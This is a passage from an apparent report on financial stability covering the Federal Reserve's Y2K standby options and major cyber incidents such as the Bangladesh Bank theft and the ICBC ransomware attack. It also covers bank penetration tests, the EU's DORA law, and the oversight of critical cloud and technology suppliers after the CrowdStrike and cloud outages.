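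The facility did little for securities dealers, which could not borrow from it directly. Banks would not commit to lending the money on to dealers, so a dealer that lost its usual lenders could not assume that its bank would lend to it.

### Options for securities dealers

On 24 August the Federal Open Market Committee approved a second facility, this one for dealers. The Standby Financing Facility sold options, each of which gave the holder the right to borrow from the New York Fed on a particular night at an interest rate fixed in relation to the target.

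Only primary dealers, the firms that trade directly with the Federal Reserve, could bid, either for themselves or for customers. The New York Fed sold the options in three weekly bundles, which together covered the business days from 23 December to 12 January. Each contract was for an overnight repo of $50 million. The loan rate, or strike rate, was 1.5 percentage points above the target, the same as for banks. Dealers had to give notice by 10 a.m. to use an option, but for the week of the new year they could wait until 11:30 a.m. if they paid 2.5 points above the target. Holders could not resell the options.

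The New York Fed held seven auctions between 20 October and 1 December, and all winning bidders paid the lowest successful bid. In the first auction it offered $18 billion of options for the new-year week and received bids for $116 billion. It enlarged the next few auctions and added two it had not planned. The price of a new-year option rose to 16 basis points (0.16 percentage points) on 3 November and fell to 2 basis points by the last auction.

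Dealers paid $6.07 million for options on $481 billion of loans. Of the $481 billion, $114 billion was for the week before the new year, $223 billion for the week that included it and $144 billion for the week after, so dealers could have borrowed at most $223 billion on any one night.

### One option in numbers

For example, a dealer might have bought one new-year contract in the first auction, when the price was 10 basis points. The Federal Reserve's target rate was 5.5% in late December, and CNNfn's *Fed steady as Y2K looms* (1999) reported that the committee left it unchanged at its last meeting of the year. Drossos and Hilton put the strike rate 1.5 points above the target, which makes it 7%.

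Money markets count 360 days in a year, so the price of the option for one night was:

$50,000,000 × 0.10% ÷ 360 = $139

If the dealer used the option, a night's interest would be:

$50,000,000 × 7% ÷ 360 = $9,722

Whether to use it depended on the rate the dealer could get elsewhere that morning.

| Market rate | Interest in the market | Interest with the option | What the dealer does | Gain or loss after paying $139 |
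|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6% | $7,778 | $9,722 | Borrows in the market | Loses $139 |
| 7% | $9,722 | $9,722 | Either | Loses $139 |
| 10% | $13,889 | $9,722 | Uses the option | Gains $4,028 |

If the market rate stayed below 7%, the dealer lost only the price of the option. If the rate rose above 7%, the dealer saved the difference between the market rate and 7%, and it came out ahead once the market rate passed 7.1%. The dealer had to buy the full week, which cost $972 for seven nights, so if it needed the option on only one night, the market rate had to pass 7.7% for it to come out ahead.

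The table leaves out the case dealers feared most, in which nobody would lend to them at any interest rate. An option holder could still have borrowed $50 million that night if it had bonds to offer as security. For a dealer facing default, being able to borrow would have been worth far more than $4,028.

The strike rate was high enough that dealers would not need the options at an ordinary year-end. Sundaresan and Wang found that from May 1991 to October 1999 the overnight repo rate was never more than 1.45 percentage points above the target, a level it reached on 30 December 1996.

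### What the Federal Reserve risked

If dealers had used many of the options at once, the New York Fed would have put up to $223 billion into a market that normally needed a small fraction of that. The overnight rate between banks could then have fallen far below the target. To prevent this, the New York Fed would have had to withdraw money the same day, possibly at a loss, and it might not have found dealers willing to trade.

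The committee knew nobody had tried such options before. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1999), members thought major funding problems were a remote possibility but judged that a frozen market would do "immeasurably greater" harm than the options might.

The committee also eased its ordinary lending terms by letting the New York Fed lend to dealers for up to 90 days instead of 60 and, from October, accept mortgage-backed securities as well as government bonds as collateral. By 1 December the New York Fed had lent $37 billion in these longer repos, all due after the new year. It also changed its settlement arrangements so that dealers could swap one security for another during a loan.

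The Bank of Canada also opened a lending facility, much like the American one for banks, and the Bank of England extended its repos to 90 days and accepted more types of collateral. Sundaresan and Wang knew of no central bank besides the Federal Reserve that sold options.

No dealer exercised an option. Overnight repo rates never came near 7%, and the rate at which banks lent to each other was often slightly below 5.5%. Drossos and Hilton think the New York Fed's ordinary operations may have been largely responsible, because the New York Fed had lent so much through normal repos that banks expected to have all the money they needed.

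### Whether the options calmed the market

Drossos and Hilton, who both worked at the New York Fed, offer two pieces of evidence that the options helped. Many dealers told the New York Fed that the options had eased their worries. The extra interest that futures markets implied for loans over the new year also fell substantially when the New York Fed published the details of the auctions, again when it announced the first results, and again when it added more auctions. Drossos and Hilton accept that they cannot prove how much of the calm the options caused.

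Sundaresan and Wang studied the question statistically, using the market for US Treasury notes. The newest note is easier to sell than an older one with nearly the same time left to run, so investors accept a slightly lower yield on it. When investors fear they won't be able to sell, they pay more for the newest note, and the gap between the two yields widens. Sundaresan and Wang averaged this gap for five-year and ten-year notes on each day from January 1999 to January 2000.

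Sundaresan and Wang then used the auctions to estimate how worried dealers were about the new year. The price of an option depends partly on how much its buyers expect interest rates to swing. In the first auction, prices implied swings 2.5 times as large in the new-year week as in the week before. By the last auction, the ratio was 1.7. Repo rates normally swing about twice as much around the end of a quarter as at other times, so dealers by then expected a calmer year-end than usual. Sundaresan and Wang also compared how many options dealers wanted at a given price. In the first auction, dealers wanted 10 times as many for the new-year week as for the week before. The ratio rose to 13 in the second auction and was 4.5 in the last.

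They estimated an equation of this form:

yield gap = effect of other influences + b × worry about the new year

The other influences were the time until the next auction of notes, the supply of new notes, and the extra interest that companies paid on short-term borrowing. The equation explained 37% of the variation in the gap without a measure of worry, 66% with the first measure, and 70% with the second. The estimate of b for the first measure was 4.7 basis points, so the fall in the ratio from its peak of 2.6 to 1.7 corresponded to a gap about 4 basis points narrower. The result held for five-year and ten-year notes separately, and when the data started in August 1998 to include the market turmoil after Russia's default.

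Sundaresan and Wang concluded that the options had eased dealers' fears and helped to narrow the gap. Their figures show only that worry and the yield gap fell together. They had only seven auctions, and they interpolated linearly between them and held the measure constant before the first and after the last. Anything else that reassured dealers between late October and early December would therefore produce much the same result. For example, the last brokerage firms certified their computers as ready in mid-November, and the New York Fed's longer repos and wider choice of securities took effect in October. Dealers may also have bid less in the later auctions because they had already bought the options they needed.

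The commercial paper market gives some further evidence that the options, or at least the Federal Reserve's help for dealers, helped calm dealers. Commercial paper is short-term, unsecured debt that companies sell to borrow money. On 30 November financial companies paid 0.31 percentage points more than the government to borrow for one month, and by 23 December they paid 1.14 points more. If dealers had relaxed only because the computers looked ready, this gap should have narrowed too. The contrast is not conclusive, because unsecured lenders have more reason to fear that a borrower will fail. It also cannot separate the effect of the options from that of the changes to ordinary repos, since both helped dealers.

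### How an unused backstop can work

Fisher called the options "flood insurance" and said the goal was for dealers to use none of them. Unlike ordinary flood insurance, which does not make a flood less likely, these options could make a shortage less likely, because the danger came from what dealers expected of each other. A dealer with an option knew it could borrow at 7% whatever happened, so it could keep trading with its customers. A firm without one could see that others were insured, so it had less reason to pull back. Committee members had expected the announcement to matter most. In its companion study of the options, the Yale Program on Financial Stability quotes one remark from the August meeting that it would be "a measure of success" if dealers used very few.

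One objection to this standard is that it makes failure hard to recognise. Officials could have claimed success whether or not dealers used the options, by saying either that the money was needed or that the promise was enough. As with the repairs, there may also never have been much danger. In June 2009 the Federal Reserve sold $12 billion of similar options to cover the end of a quarter, and dealers again used none, which is consistent with the promise being enough or with there being little danger.

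The better evidence comes from before the new year. Dealers paid for the options, so at least some thought they might need to use them. The cost of borrowing over the new year also fell on days when the New York Fed released news about the auctions, which suggests that the promise to lend made a difference. Computer repairs went on gradually for months, so they do not easily explain these falls. The falls do not show that a crisis would have followed without the options.

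The cost of an unnecessary backstop also matters. The options earned the Federal Reserve about $6 million, and it used up the extra banknotes by ordering fewer the next year, with a face value of $67 billion instead of $267 billion. Even for someone who doubts that the lending programme was needed, it is therefore much easier to defend than the repair bill. A bank that expects the central bank to lend may also prepare less for the next shock, and this effect is harder to measure. The 1.5-point charge was meant to limit it, but nobody has measured whether it did.

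## Cyber attacks: from the Bangladesh Bank theft to tests, exercises and law

The Year 2000 problem had a known date and nobody trying to make it worse, whereas a cyber attacker chooses the day and the target, and can hide in a bank's network while preparing. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) note in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* that financial firms took more than half a year on average to notice a breach. An attacker may steal data, shut systems down or alter records. Altered records can take especially long to repair because the bank has to work out which records are still correct.

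### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

Bangladesh's central bank kept dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sent its payment orders through SWIFT. ISACA's *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist* explains that SWIFT carries messages between banks but does not move money. The bank that holds the account receives the order and makes the payment.

In early February 2016, thieves who had broken into Bangladesh Bank's computers tried to transfer $951 million out of its account at the New York Fed, according to Fortune (2016). They stole the credentials that staff used to approve payments, then sent 35 orders on a Thursday night, just before the Bangladeshi weekend. Thirty orders aroused suspicion and failed, partly because a typing error in one prompted a manual check. The New York Fed paid the other five, worth $101 million.

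The thieves had also installed software that interfered with the bank's records of its SWIFT messages and then deleted the evidence, according to a legal complaint quoted in PYMNTS's *Anatomy Of A Bank Heist, SWIFT-ly Done By Phishers*. When Bangladesh Bank officials finally discovered the orders, they sent urgent requests to stop the payments. A bank in Sri Lanka cancelled its payment and returned $20 million, Financial Advisor reported. The remaining $81 million had gone to accounts at a bank in the Philippines, and from there to casinos. In 2018 the United States charged a North Korean programmer over the theft.

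The parties disagreed about who was at fault. SWIFT called it an internal problem at Bangladesh Bank and said its core messaging service was intact. Researchers at the defence company BAE Systems largely agreed. They blamed the bank's poorly secured computers and found that the thieves had not exploited a flaw in SWIFT's software, according to Dark Reading's *Malware At Root Of Bangladesh Bank Heist Lies To SWIFT Financial Platform*. Bangladeshi police blamed both the bank and SWIFT, and said a new SWIFT settlement system installed the previous autumn might have let the thieves in. A committee of the US Congress investigated the New York Fed's role in the theft, according to Fortune (2016).

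The $81 million loss was too small to threaten the financial system, but the method was more worrying because the false orders looked genuine to the bank that received them. SWIFT had about 11,000 members, and a thief who broke into one with weak security could send orders that even well-protected banks would carry out.

SWIFT responded with a Customer Security Programme, which from 2017 set 16 compulsory controls, such as separating the computers that send SWIFT messages from the rest of a bank's network. Members must declare each year whether they comply, and can ask to see the declarations of the banks they deal with. SWIFT may report members that fall short to their supervisors. The programme resembles the Joint Year 2000 Council's web pages, but SWIFT could also set rules for its customers. At first, banks assessed themselves, which is weak evidence of security, but since 2021 SWIFT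 has required an independent assessment.

Regulators mostly relied on existing duties. In June 2016 American bank supervisors reminded banks to review their controls over payment messages. In 2018 the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks that sets standards for payment systems, published a strategy against this type of fraud. The committee asked the operators of payment systems and messaging networks to set security requirements for their members and to help them detect false payment orders and respond quickly.

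### The attack on ICBC's American broker

On 8 November 2023, ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) disabled the New York brokerage of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), China's largest bank. The brokerage settled and financed trades in US government bonds for other firms. Its email also stopped working, and employees switched to Google's, according to The Star's *Inside Wall Street’s scramble after ICBC hack* (2023).

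A firm in this business receives bonds all day and needs money to pay for them, much of it from repos. After the attack, bonds kept arriving for settlement, but ICBC's brokerage could not get into its systems. The US Treasury, quoted in The Stack's *US Treasury confirms $9 billion ICBC ransomware impact*, said the bonds arrived "with no funds backing the trades". The brokerage ended up owing $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the bank through which it settled. The brokerage's net capital, the money it had on hand to meet claims, was $480.7 million, about one-nineteenth of the debt.

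ICBC in China sent cash to help its brokerage repay BNY Mellon, and staff processed trades by hand. SecurityWeek reported that ICBC's own banking systems were unaffected, so it could still help. BNY Mellon asked the Federal Reserve to keep Fedwire open late to give more time for settling trades. It also cut its electronic connection to the brokerage until an outside firm certified that reconnecting was safe. The brokerage told its clients to take their business elsewhere in the meantime.

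The disruption was visible in the market. The value of Treasury bonds that did not arrive as promised in repo trades rose from $25.5 billion to $62.2 billion in a day, according to Finadium, quoting Bloomberg. An auction of 30-year bonds the day after the attack went badly, though ThePrint reported that it was unclear whether the attack had contributed. By Friday, traders in Europe said the bond market seemed to be working normally.

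The brokerage was medium-sized, and the largest bond dealers did not settle through it. Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, warned that another firm in the same position might default because it could not find enough money, and that other defaults could follow. He argued for sending more Treasury trades through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and still pays one if the other fails. The SEC adopted a rule requiring this in December 2023, though it had proposed the rule more than a year before the attack. A clearing house would contain a default, but it would not get a broker's computers working again, and it would be another system that has to keep running.

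The SEC later found that the brokerage had failed to keep accurate records for nearly four months after the attack, according to Tech Monitor. It censured the firm but did not fine it, because the firm had cooperated and acted promptly to repair the damage, Banking Dive reported.

### Restarting within two hours

In June 2016, a few months after the Bangladesh theft, the CPMI and the international organisation of securities regulators published guidance on cyber attacks for financial market infrastructures. They said a payment system or clearing house should be able to restart its critical operations safely within two hours of a disruption, and to complete settlement by the end of that day even after an extreme but plausible attack.

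Restarting within two hours is realistic after a power cut if a second site has a good copy of the records. After a cyber attack, the copy may be as corrupt as the original, because the system that sends true records to the second site also sends false ones. Patrikis had made a similar objection in 1998 to backup centres that ran the same software. An operator that restarts too soon may make thousands of wrong payments, which are final once made. The guidance therefore tells operators to use judgement and not to restart if that would spread the damage. This makes the target safer but harder to enforce, since an operator that misses it can say it was being careful.

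The two bodies reviewed progress in 2022 and found that a small number of infrastructures still lacked adequate plans for meeting the two-hour target, which they called a serious concern. Some had also not tested their plans against sufficiently extreme attacks. National authorities have added more detail. The Bank of Canada (2021), for example, expects the infrastructures it oversees to have a full testing programme, share information about threats and learn from past attacks.

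### Hired attackers

The Bank of England introduced a stronger kind of test, called CBEST, in 2014. Instead of asking a bank to describe its defences, it has the bank pay specialists to break in. A test runs as follows:

1. The bank and its supervisor agree which important services to test, such as payments.
2. One company researches who might attack the bank and how, using the information that a real attacker could find.
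3. Another company uses these methods against the live systems. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so its security staff respond as they would to a real intruder.
4. The bank writes a plan to fix what the testers found, and the supervisor follows it up.

The ECB published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. It drew on CBEST and a Dutch scheme, and it lets authorities in several countries accept the result of a single test. The attack phase normally lasts at least 12 weeks because a patient intruder may also take months.

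These tests have no pass or fail grade, and the results for individual banks stay secret because publishing them would help real attackers. The Bank of England does publish general findings, which show that testers have got in year after year through ordinary weaknesses such as poor passwords, missing security updates and staff who give away too much information. This repetition suggests that banks fix the particular weaknesses the testers used more readily than the habits that produced them.

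### Exercises and stress tests

Even a well-defended bank may not know whom to contact when another bank stops making payments. Authorities and firms practise this in exercises, working through a simulated attack and deciding what to do at each stage. In 2019 the Bank of France led the first such exercise for the G7. Over three days, 24 authorities responded to malicious software in a product that many financial firms used. The G7 held another exercise in 2024, before the one in May 2026. Industry bodies also run their own, including Quantum Dawn in the United States.

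The best evidence that exercises are useful is that they have led to new safeguards. A series of American exercises in 2014 and 2015 convinced banks that a firm could lose all its account records, leaving customers unable to reach their money. The industry then set up Sheltered Harbor, a scheme in which banks store a protected copy of customer account data every night, in a standard format and cut off from their own networks. FS-ISAC, the industry's information-sharing body, also studies how firms responded to each exercise and real incident and looks for gaps, according to its *Resilience in Action* (2024).

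A cyber stress test assesses how well banks would recover after a successful attack. The ECB ran its first in 2024, with 109 banks it supervised directly. In the scenario, every preventive measure failed and an attacker severely damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. All the banks answered a questionnaire and submitted documents on how they would respond. Twenty-eight banks, chosen to cover different business models and countries, also had to restore their systems in practice and show evidence to supervisors, who visited them.

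In July 2024 the ECB concluded that banks generally had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. It wanted banks to plan for a wider range of attacks, be able to meet their own recovery targets, and better estimate their losses and their dependence on outside suppliers. Supervisors gave each bank its findings and used them in the annual review of its risks, but the test did not directly change any bank's capital requirements. Only 28 of the 109 banks had to prove that they could recover, so the conclusion about the other 81 rests mainly on their written answers.

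The Bank of England's tests start from the financial system as a whole. Its *Financial Stability in Focus* lists the services that must continue, including payments, deposits, lending and insurance. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee has set a limit on disruption to payments, under which banks should complete them by the end of the day they are due. In the scenario for the Bank's 2022 test, an attacker had corrupted the data behind retail payments. The test showed that meeting the limit could sometimes do more harm than missing it, if banks sent payments they could not trust. The two-hour target raises the same difficulty.

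### Incident reporting and the EU's law

Supervisors can respond only to attacks they know about. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2024) suggests that official figures may understate the number of cyber incidents and the losses from them, because firms report late, worry about their reputations and, in many countries, have no formal duty to report.

American bank regulators introduced such a duty in 2022. A bank must tell its main federal regulator about a serious computer incident as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after deciding that one has happened. An incident is serious if it materially disrupts the bank's services, or is reasonably likely to, or if it could threaten financial stability. Companies that provide services to banks must promptly tell their customers about disruptions that last, or may last, four hours or more. The rule requires only notice, not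 a form or a full account, so that engineers can get on with repairs. Its weakness is that the 36 hours begin only when the bank decides that an incident is serious, so a bank that is slow to decide can also be slow to report.

The European Union went further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. It replaced a patchwork of guidance and national rules with one law for about 20 types of financial firm, including banks, insurers, investment firms and payment companies. The main duties are these:

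- Management: the board is responsible for the firm's technology risk. The firm must know which systems support its important services, protect them, keep backups and maintain a recovery plan.
- Reporting: a firm must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first one, and a final report within a month of the fuller one.
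- Testing: every firm must test its important systems. Those that authorities select for their size and importance must also undergo an attack on live systems at least every three years, which made the voluntary TIBER-EU approach compulsory for them.
- Suppliers: a firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, include certain terms in them and plan how to leave a supplier. A separate part of the law gives European authorities direct oversight of the most important suppliers.

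The 24-hour limit closes most of the gap in the American rule, since a European firm cannot delay its first report indefinitely by postponing the classification. But a firm may have to describe an attack before understanding it. DORA lets smaller firms do less, but a small insurer still has to build a register and a testing programme that a large bank already had. The law is too recent for anyone to know whether European firms now recover faster. Compliance would show that firms have plans and have tested them, but the ECB found that this is different from being able to meet their own recovery targets.

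### How an attack on one bank would spread

No attack has stopped one of the largest American banks from sending payments, so Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee calculated what would happen if one did. They used confidential records of Fedwire payments from 2018, when banks sent about $2.8 trillion a day through the system. The five most active banks sent close to half the total.

They took each day in turn and supposed that one of those five could receive payments but not send any until the next day, like the stricken bank in the hypothetical case at the start. Every other bank made the same payments as it really had. They then worked out how much each bank would have had in its account at the Federal Reserve that evening, and compared it with this threshold:

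threshold = average balance over the previous 30 days − 2 × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the balance usually varies from day to day. A bank counted as "impaired" if its balance fell below the threshold. For example, a bank might hold $10 billion on average, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, so its threshold is $8 billion. One evening it held $10.5 billion, but $3 billion of that had come from the bank under attack. Without that $3 billion, it would have held $7.5 billion and counted as impaired.

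Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) estimated in the journal version of *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* that an attack on one of the five would impair 31% of the network on average. The 2021 revision of the working paper had put the figure at 38% of bank assets, excluding the bank under attack. In that revision, only about 6% of banks by number were impaired, but they included some of the largest, because the biggest banks mostly pay each other.

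The analysis also let other banks react by holding back payments to protect their balances. This hardly changed the number of impaired banks, but the payments banks did not make could exceed 2.5 times the country's daily economic output. In the working paper, five days of disruption raised the total shortfall from $122 billion to about $1 trillion. An attacker who picked a day when the target was making unusually large payments could increase the damage by about 25%, and one who somehow knew the worst day in advance could increase it by 63%.

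In this study, an impaired bank is one with an unusually low balance. It has not failed, and it could borrow from another bank or the Federal Reserve. The calculation assumes that the bank under attack has no other way to send payments and that the authorities do nothing. The 31% is therefore an estimate of how much of the network might need help.

A real attack suggests how much these assumptions matter. Kotidis and Schreft (2023), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System*, studied a cyberattack lasting several days on a company through which many American banks sent payments. They do not disclose its name or the dates. The company shut down its systems to limit the damage, so its customers had to use slower, more manual ways of reaching Fedwire. On the first and worst day, those banks sent an estimated 46% less by value than they would have without the attack, based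 on a comparison with banks that did not use the company. Without any backup, the fall would have been 100%.

The attack disrupted 0.32% of Fedwire payments that day. Kotidis and Schreft calculated that the figure would have been 0.7% if the banks had not switched to other methods, so the backup plans prevented more than half of the disruption. The Federal Reserve also kept Fedwire open into the evening, and banks used the extra hours to send larger payments.

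The shortage still reached banks with no connection to the company. Smaller ones borrowed from the Federal Reserve's discount window, most larger ones borrowed from other banks, and the very largest used their own reserves. Because they found money and made payments late into the evening, they mostly avoided passing the shortage on to a third group of banks. The backup methods were cheap, but many banks were slow to switch because using them required advance authorisation and staff who could prove their identity.

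### Why no attack has caused a systemic crisis

The IMF (2024) found that cyber incidents had not so far been systemic, though it thought severe ones had become more likely. In a text reposted by Publicnow (2024), the Bank of England judged that the attack on ICBC and two attacks on technology suppliers had not affected financial stability but had shown how an incident could spread.

Resilience is part of the explanation. In the case that Kotidis and Schreft measured, preparations halved the damage, and the central bank's longer hours and loans helped contain the rest. This is better evidence that preparation works than anyone had for the Year 2000 repairs.

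Luck also helped limit the damage. The banks that used the affected company were fairly large on average, but the country's biggest banks, which send most payments, usually connect to Fedwire directly. When Eisenbach and colleagues simulated a failure at a supplier with several large and medium-sized customers, about 60% of banks by assets became impaired. ICBC's brokerage happened to have a rich parent company whose own computers still worked. At Bangladesh Bank, a typing error helped save much of the $951 million.

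The damage from a cyber attack also depends on when it happens. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), in *When It Rains, It Pours*, estimated that an attack on one of the five largest banks during the market turmoil of late February and early March 2020 would have had about 50% more impact than in the rest of that year. On 20 March 2020, ransomware hit Finastra, which supplied payment services to banks, and the company disconnected its servers. By then the Federal Reserve had lent heavily to calm markets during the pandemic, which also had the unintended effect of leaving banks with more money to absorb missed payments from a cyber attack.

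A third explanation is attackers' motives. Eisenbach and colleagues cite figures for 2020 in which criminals seeking money were responsible for 67% of malicious breaches with a known source, across all industries. A thief needs the payment system to work, at least until the money arrives, and a ransomware gang wants a victim that can pay. States have the skill to do more damage, but many of them keep money in the same system. This restraint is distinct from resilience and luck, and regulators have little control over it. It could disappear in a war, or if someone who wanted to cause a crisis acquired the skill to do so.

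In *When machines attack*, Crisanto, Currat and Yong (2026) report that AI lets less skilled people attempt attacks that once needed scarce experts. The European Systemic Risk Board, in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), describes a lasting increase in systemic cyber risk and says there is no fully effective remedy yet.

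## The CrowdStrike outage and the oversight of shared technology suppliers

A technical failure can disrupt many financial firms at once, even when no one has attacked them. On 19 July 2024 the American company CrowdStrike, whose software protects computers from hackers, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows machines around the world. TechRadar's *UK finance regulator wants businesses to better prepare for IT meltdowns* (2024) reported that the update crashed 8.5 million machines and cost the banking industry an estimated $1.15 billion.

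### How one update stopped so many machines

Security software has to watch everything a computer does, so it runs with deep access to the operating system, and a fault in it can stop the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sent its program, Falcon, small files describing new kinds of attack. An error in that day's file made Windows crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines that had already loaded it crashed again whenever they restarted, and technicians had to repair them by hand.

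The outage disrupted some financial services but not others. The London Stock Exchange's service for publishing company news failed, but share trading continued. In Australia, some Commonwealth Bank customers could not make instant transfers. Withdrawals from British cash machines jumped that morning, according to FStech's *FCA tells financial firms to increase operational resilience after CrowdStrike chaos*.

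Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) questioned firms during and after the outage. In *CrowdStrike outage*, it reported that no part of the industry had been hit harder than the others and that consumers had suffered little harm. Firms that had listed their most important services, and the systems behind each one, knew which machines to repair first. Those that had also traced their suppliers' suppliers could quickly tell where else they were exposed. This mattered because some of the firms that CrowdStrike's update disabled provided services to other financial firms.

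The FCA gave its own resilience rules some of the credit. That is plausible, but the FCA relied on what firms told it and gave no recovery times to compare.

The FCA advised firms to test updates before installing them, to release them to one group of staff at a time, and to consider running some machines on a different operating system. The advice on updates was sound, but it would not have helped much during the outage because CrowdStrike sent the kind of file that caused it to all customers at once, and they had no way to delay it. CrowdStrike later promised to release these files in stages and give customers more control. Only CrowdStrike could make those changes, and the FCA did not supervise the company.

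### The Amazon outage and the gap in supervision

On 20 October 2025, a software error disrupted Amazon Web Services, the largest of the cloud companies, which rent out computers and storage over the internet. The error, in Virginia, left programs unable to find the address of a database that many other Amazon services depended on. In Britain, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, which all belong to Lloyds Banking Group, had trouble using their accounts.

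British regulators could require Lloyds to prepare for such a failure, but they could not require Amazon to do anything. A bank can write conditions into its contract, though a small bank has little bargaining power with Amazon. Banks also cannot see how many other banks depend on the same data centre. This gap in oversight was narrower in the United States, where supervisors have long had the power to examine companies that provide services to banks.

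Outside suppliers also cause many ordinary failures. They were the leading cause of the incidents that firms reported to the FCA between 2022 and 2023. In the EU, they caused a third of technology failures, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026).

Using a few large suppliers can still make each bank safer. Suppose ten banks run their own computers, and each is down for ten hours a year, on different days. They then all move to one cloud company, which fails for five hours a year. Each bank is now down for half as long, but during those five hours none of the ten can make a payment, and customers cannot turn to another bank. Crockett's point about lending standards also applies here, because each bank has made a sensible choice but the system has become more fragile.

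In 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA asked 196 firms about their use of AI. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the three largest cloud providers accounted for 79% of the cloud-provider relationships that firms reported. Firms described many of these relationships as both critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving. The 79% is a share of relationships, so it does not show how much of the firms' work would stop if one provider failed.

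### How the EU oversees suppliers

DORA, the EU law that sets duties for financial firms, also lets European authorities oversee their most important suppliers. Three bodies share this work: the European Banking Authority and its counterparts for insurance and for securities markets. They start from the registers in which firms must list their technology contracts. Combining the registers shows them which suppliers many firms have in common. They then consider:

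- how many firms rely on the supplier, and how important those firms are;
- whether the firms use it for critical functions;
- how hard it would be to replace;
- how much a large failure would disrupt the financial system.

This is close to the test that IMF, BIS and FSB staff proposed for banks in 2009, which was also based on size, links to other institutions and the availability of substitutes. A supplier can object before the authorities decide.

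ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first designations on 18 November 2025. PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA* names all 19 companies. They include four big cloud providers (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle), two data companies (Bloomberg and LSEG), three telecommunications companies (Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange) and two data centre operators (Equinix and InterXion). Most of the others, such as Accenture, IBM and Tata Consultancy Services, run or build computer systems for their clients.

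One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each supplier. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to cooperate with an inquiry, the authority can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for every day of delay, for up to six months. A company with an annual turnover of €365 billion could owe up to €10 million a day.

The authorities have less power over what the supplier does next. The supplier can reject a recommendation if it explains why, and the overseer can publicise a poor explanation. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks suspend or end their contracts with the supplier. This threat is hard to believe for a large cloud company, because moving a bank's systems is slow and risky, and forcing many banks to move at once could cause the very disruption the law is meant to prevent.

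Oversight is also limited because many of the suppliers are American. The EU has designated the European subsidiaries of some, but regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, according to Clancy and Pielichata (2026) in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*.

### How Britain oversees suppliers

Britain passed its law in 2023 but had not designated any suppliers under it when Amazon's service failed in October 2025. Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the government why. The next month a minister said she expected the first designations within a year, according to The Korea Herald's *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*.

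The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA recommend suppliers for oversight, and the Treasury decides whether a supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. HM Treasury (2024) expected to take about six months over each recommendation. If a supplier meets this test, the regulators can demand information from it, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules for it. The supplier must tell them about serious outages. They oversee only the services that matter to the financial system as a whole.

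The UK government named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties (CTPs) in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), and their designations took effect on 13 July 2026. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. It included BlackRock because of Aladdin, a platform that many investment managers use, and Form3 because of its payment services.

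| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Three European authorities | The Treasury, on regulators' advice |
| First designations | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Suppliers designated by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Main way of changing a supplier's behaviour | Recommendations | Rules for suppliers |
| Last resort | National supervisors make firms suspend or end contracts | Regulators bar the supplier from serving financial firms |

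Five corporate groups are on both lists: Amazon, Bloomberg, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In January 2026 the European and British authorities agreed to cooperate in overseeing suppliers, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The British regulators have not yet decided who will pay for this oversight. They are asking for views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover their costs, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

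CrowdStrike is on neither list, possibly because a bank can replace its security software more easily than its cloud provider. But a bank cannot replace that software on the morning of an outage. Criteria that emphasise long-term dependence can miss a supplier whose product is replaceable but can stop thousands of machines at once.

### The first test

Google's cloud service in London failed for about eight hours on 20 October 2026, exactly a year after the Amazon outage. Google blamed a "power event" at a site run by another company. Customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers for several hours, according to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*. The Business Times' *Google Cloud services down in UK* reported that some customers of HSBC and Lloyds Banking Group also had trouble, although Lloyds said its app was working normally.

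Reuters described Google's outage as the first major test of the new rules in *Europe's financial regulators query Google over cloud outage that hit banks*, which CNA carried. The European Banking Authority and the FCA both contacted Google, and the Treasury Committee asked the British regulators how they had responded and how much financial harm customers had suffered. Britain had designated Google only three months earlier, so the outage is weak evidence about whether oversight can prevent failures, but it does show that designation does not guarantee reliable service. In November a Microsoft outage lasted 24 hours.

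### Whether oversight of suppliers lets banks off

Nikhil Rathi, the head of the FCA, argued for direct oversight because a single failure can spread through the system when thousands of firms use the same provider (EIN Presswire, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties*, 2026). An overseer can also question a supplier once on behalf of all the banks that use it. Otherwise, thousands of banks would have to send their own inspectors or, more likely, accept the supplier's assurances. Before the CrowdStrike outage, for example, an overseer could have asked why the company did not release files like the faulty update in stages, although nobody can know whether the overseer would have thought to ask.

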